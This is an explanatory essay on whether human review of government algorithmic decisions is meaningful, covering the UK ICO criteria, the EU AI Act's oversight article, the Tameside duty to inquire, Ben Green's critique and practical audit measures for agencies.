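Regulators sometimes examine whether human review is adequate, not just whether a human is involved. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €825 million for suspending or removing drivers automatically without proper notice or adequate human review, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022, so the fine came about four years after the period investigated. Uber said it would appeal. The case concerned a private company, and the main fault was that computers acted before anyone reviewed the decision. It would be much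 harder to detect an official who reviews every case but has stopped considering alternatives.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. An early draft of the member states' response appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. The member states agreed their position in October 2026 and must now negotiate it with the European Parliament, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Article 22 stays as it is until the two sides agree.

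### What the UK counts as meaningful involvement

The UK has loosened its version of the rule. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have been allowed to make most significant decisions by computer alone, provided they tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

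Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The safeguards for such decisions therefore apply only when that involvement is missing. If an official's part in a visa refusal counts as meaningful, the applicant can't use these safeguards, however much the software influenced the result.

The regulator's draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives five criteria for meaningful involvement. The person should:

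- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The official should meet these criteria in every case, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The organisation should also keep a record of what she did. Designing the software or only entering the data does not count as involvement.

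UK law does not govern the officials in the table, but their cases show what the criteria would and would not detect.

| Official | Power to change the result | Likely verdict under the draft criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Australian aged-care delegate, for ongoing home support | None | Not meaningful |
| Spanish police officer | Can raise a risk level but not lower it | Doubtful whenever she thinks the level is too high |
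| Polish job-centre clerk | Full, on paper | Depends on whether she really assessed the profile, which the file does not show |
| US immigration supervisor after June 2017 | Full | Probably meaningful, although the software no longer recommended release |
| Colorado child-protection team | Full | Meaningful |

The criteria are good at detecting when an official has lost the power to decide. They would also detect when an official had merely clicked to accept a recommendation from IPIC, the Home Office's immigration tool, if the regulator asked for the record of what the official had considered. They are much worse at detecting when an official could choose differently but no longer thinks of it. A trained caseworker with full authority could read the whole file on the late housing claim, follow the recommendation to refuse it and meet all five criteria without thinking of backdating.

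Agencies are also the first to judge whether the rules cover their own systems. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment by the regulator (the ICO), notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" and therefore outside the rules. It cites a survey of organisations that have adopted AI, in which 84% said they check the AI's outputs and 67% reported significant checking. These answers don't show whether the checks ever changed a decision.

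The criteria are not yet final. The ICO updated its draft guidance on 31 March 2026 and plans to use the final version in a statutory code of practice, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as still "forthcoming" in mid-November.

A separate transparency rule is broader because it covers central government tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, even if an official makes the decision. Departments must publish details of these tools, and by November 2025 the register listed more than 100. People need to know that a tool exists before they can ask how an official used it, and the register at least lets them find out. Publication does not guarantee a remedy, though. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September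 2026) called the UK's rules on AI "patchy and confused" and warned that some people harmed by AI would get no redress.

### The duty to find out before relying on a tool

English public law contains an older duty that applies whether or not a decision counts as automated. In the 1970s a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, decided to keep its selective grammar schools and abandon an approved plan to replace them. The education secretary doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, so he ordered it to carry out the plan. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against him.

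Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information" (quoted in *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps*, 2023). The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that this duty should extend to the tools officials use. If AI materially influences a decision, the public authority should find out whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as gathering the facts of the case. The more it relies on the system, the more it should find out. For instance, a council whose software displays "late claim, refuse" would have to know whether the software can take account of a hospital letter.

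The current standard is lenient. In a 2014 case about the remains of Richard III, the High Court held that an authority does not breach its duty to inquire just because further inquiries would have been sensible. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook, questions whether that is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests that courts review decisions more closely where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the current standard is adequate, because facts about a tool's reliability become central once an authority relies on it heavily.

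Courts could adopt Huq's approach more easily, since it requires no new standard. But a claimant would have to discover that the authority used a tool and then show substantial reliance on it, which is the same problem of proof as under the SCHUFA test. Craig's version would help more where the stakes are high and the evidence of reliance is weak.

There is some precedent for making an authority investigate its software. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had not done enough to check whether its facial-recognition system was biased. That part of the ruling rested on equality law, not on *Tameside*.

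The duty is more useful for identifying institutions that don't understand their software than officials who defer to it. A visa officer with six minutes for a file can't investigate the software, so her department has to do it and tell her what she needs to know. In Poland, asking how the designers built the profiling tool might have revealed that they had misapplied a psychometric model. But an authority could investigate its tool thoroughly, satisfy a court, and still employ officials who follow the tool when the evidence in front of them contradicts it.

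### What the EU AI Act requires of oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, whether or not the decision is solely automated. These include many systems that public bodies use to decide on benefits, migration and policing. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The body that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

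Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output, which it calls automation bias. This improves on rules written on the assumption that a person who is present will catch mistakes. But awareness is a modest requirement, and it is not clear that training would have helped the people in Green and Chen's experiment, who gave risk a different weight after seeing a score, apparently without noticing. Article 14 does not mention selective adherence, although the evidence for it among officials is at least as good as the evidence for automation bias.

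Article 14 of the EU AI Act is a better test of whether an algorithm has narrowed what an official can do than of whether it has narrowed what she considers. An agency that forbade every override of a high-risk system could hardly comply. But an agency could comply on paper by providing an override button and certifying that its officials are trained, even if their caseloads leave them no time to use the button or their training. A regulator would need to examine workloads and actual decisions to detect this.

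Some tools will fall outside the Act because its definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Australia's health department describes its aged-care tool that way. Simple rules can bind an official as tightly as machine learning can, so a definition based on the technology will miss some of the worst cases.

Public bodies do not have to meet these requirements yet. An amending regulation, also part of the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the high-risk rules for most of the systems discussed here until 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. As passed in 2024, the Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply. A ministry with an old tool may therefore have longer to comply than one that buys a new tool in 2028.

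### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiment with Chen, thinks lawmakers rely on the wrong safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) collects 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty of them, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made by "solely" automated means. Others are stricter. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that use facial recognition.

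Green found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that human oversight works. When they did cite research on how people use algorithms, they usually raised concerns, especially that people rely too much on the advice. He objects to these policies because most of the research shows that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them, and because the policies make flawed tools look acceptable. Agencies and suppliers can then blame the official in charge for errors she could not have prevented.

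Officials sometimes provide a useful check, so the first objection goes too far if it means they never do. Staff in Allegheny County investigated many families whose scores were mistakenly low, and the Colorado teams seldom changed their minds because of a score. But Green's claim is about reliability, and these officials had time, extra information and an easy way to disagree. A law that only requires a human decision doesn't guarantee any of these. Later events support the second objection, since Veterans Affairs and the engineer who built its contract tool both pointed to the staff's review in their defense.

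Green would keep human oversight and allow government algorithms, but he proposes that an agency justify in writing any use of an algorithm for high-stakes decisions before it begins. The agency must show evidence that the planned oversight works and that the tool improves officials' decisions. The public must then be able to review the justification, and the agency needs democratic approval before it may use the tool. Adding a human reviewer does not make a tool acceptable if it violates fundamental rights or is poorly suited to the task.

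This would have raised useful questions publicly in Australia, where the government ended overrides before anyone had tested the final aged-care formula against independent judgements. It could also become routine paperwork. Canada already publishes impact assessments, and the one for its visitor visa software found "little to no impact" on people's rights. Approval at the start is also limited because agencies change their tools. ICE's detention software in 2018 was very different from the version it launched nationwide in 2013. Green's test would have to be repeated after each major change, and with officials who have used the tool long enough to form habits.

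A disappointing average result also shouldn't settle whether officials may override a tool. Green himself accepts that algorithms can't adapt to circumstances their rules don't cover, and Australia's Ombudsman wants an override for aged care for much the same reason. In a hypothetical example, a formula gets 970 of 1,000 cases right, and ten of its 30 errors concern people with unusual needs that the form can't record. An official corrects eight of those ten but spoils 12 ordinary cases that the formula had right. Errors rise from 30 to 34, so she does worse than the formula on a simple count. But the eight people might have gone without essential care, while the other 12 lost a small amount of funding. The agency could keep most of the benefit by allowing overrides only for facts that the tool doesn't take into account, much as Spain limits increases in a risk level after the first assessment.

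Another reply to Green is that courts can examine an official's reasons instead of trusting her signature. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, consider how the courts' existing principles apply to officials who trust a system too much. English law already forbids officials to follow a policy so rigidly that they ignore the individual case, and a judge could apply the same rule to officials who follow a tool blindly. In the humanities grants case, an American court obtained the prompt and ChatGPT's answers and found no meaningful check on the answers.

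But that case was unusually well documented, and few people can afford to sue over a single benefit decision. An official may sincerely give reasons that leave out a score's influence. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has acknowledged that judicial review may not suit automated decisions well, according to Mondaq. It has begun a project on the subject, which it described as arguably "the most significant current challenge in public law". Courts can correct some bad decisions, but lawsuits are a poor way to find out how often officials defer to algorithmic advice.

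### Measures that agencies could test

Agencies could do more to detect narrowing without new legislation. The most informative measure is still the blind decision, made before the official sees the algorithm's advice, which an agency could require on a random sample of cases. If officials change their first answer after seeing the advice in about 10% of cases, an agency needs roughly 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.03², or 384, cases to estimate that share to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence. For an office that handles 20,000 claims a year, that is under 2% of claims, and at five extra minutes each the work would take 32 hours.

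An independent reviewer could then focus on cases where the official's first answer differed from the tool's. The reviewer should count both the right answers that officials gave up and the good advice they rejected, because someone who has written down an answer may defend it too stubbornly. This sample would have to supplement the review of every case, since spot checks do not count as meaningful involvement under the ICO's draft.

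Publishing override rates is cheaper but reveals less. The figures would be more useful if agencies showed whether overrides made outcomes harsher or more lenient, reported groups of applicants separately, and noted the software version. Spain would also need to say that its officers can't lower a score. Managers may treat the published rate as a target, and an office can easily raise it by encouraging staff to override more. An agency could guard against this by checking whether decisions in the blind sample become more accurate as the rate changes.

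An agency could make the duty to give reasons more equal than it is with IPIC by asking for the same short explanation after every override and after a random tenth of acceptances. If the request appears only after the official has clicked, she can't know which acceptances she will have to explain. The agency could test this on a random half of its staff and ask independent reviewers whether any additional overrides were right. It should also check whether staff are pasting in stock phrases or having a language model write the reasons, since either would defeat the purpose.

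Of these measures, a public log of changes to override rules would probably do the most good for the effort involved. Each entry would give the date, the old and new rules, the reason and the person who approved the change. The log should also cover changes to the options that the software can recommend. With such a log, the public would not have had to wait a year to learn that ICE had removed release from those options, and researchers could more easily compare decisions before and after a change. An agency can disclose that officers need a manager's approval to override without revealing which answers make an applicant high risk. This answers the objection that applicants would exploit the information, which the Home Office raised about its visa ratings and other agencies may raise too. An outsider could test the log by picking an old decision and trying to work out which options the official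 had that day.

The agency should also name a senior official who owns the system. She would answer for its design, its testing and the rules for overriding it, so that caseworkers answer only for their own part in a decision. This fits the Joint Committee on Human Rights' view that responsibility should lie with those best able to prevent harm. The owner needs the power and budget to suspend the tool, or she will be answerable for decisions she can't change. The agency could test this in a drill by giving her a faulty result and timing how long she takes to explain it, find other people affected and stop the rule that caused it. In Australia, unlawful benefit cancellations continued for at least nine months after outside lawyers noticed the problem.
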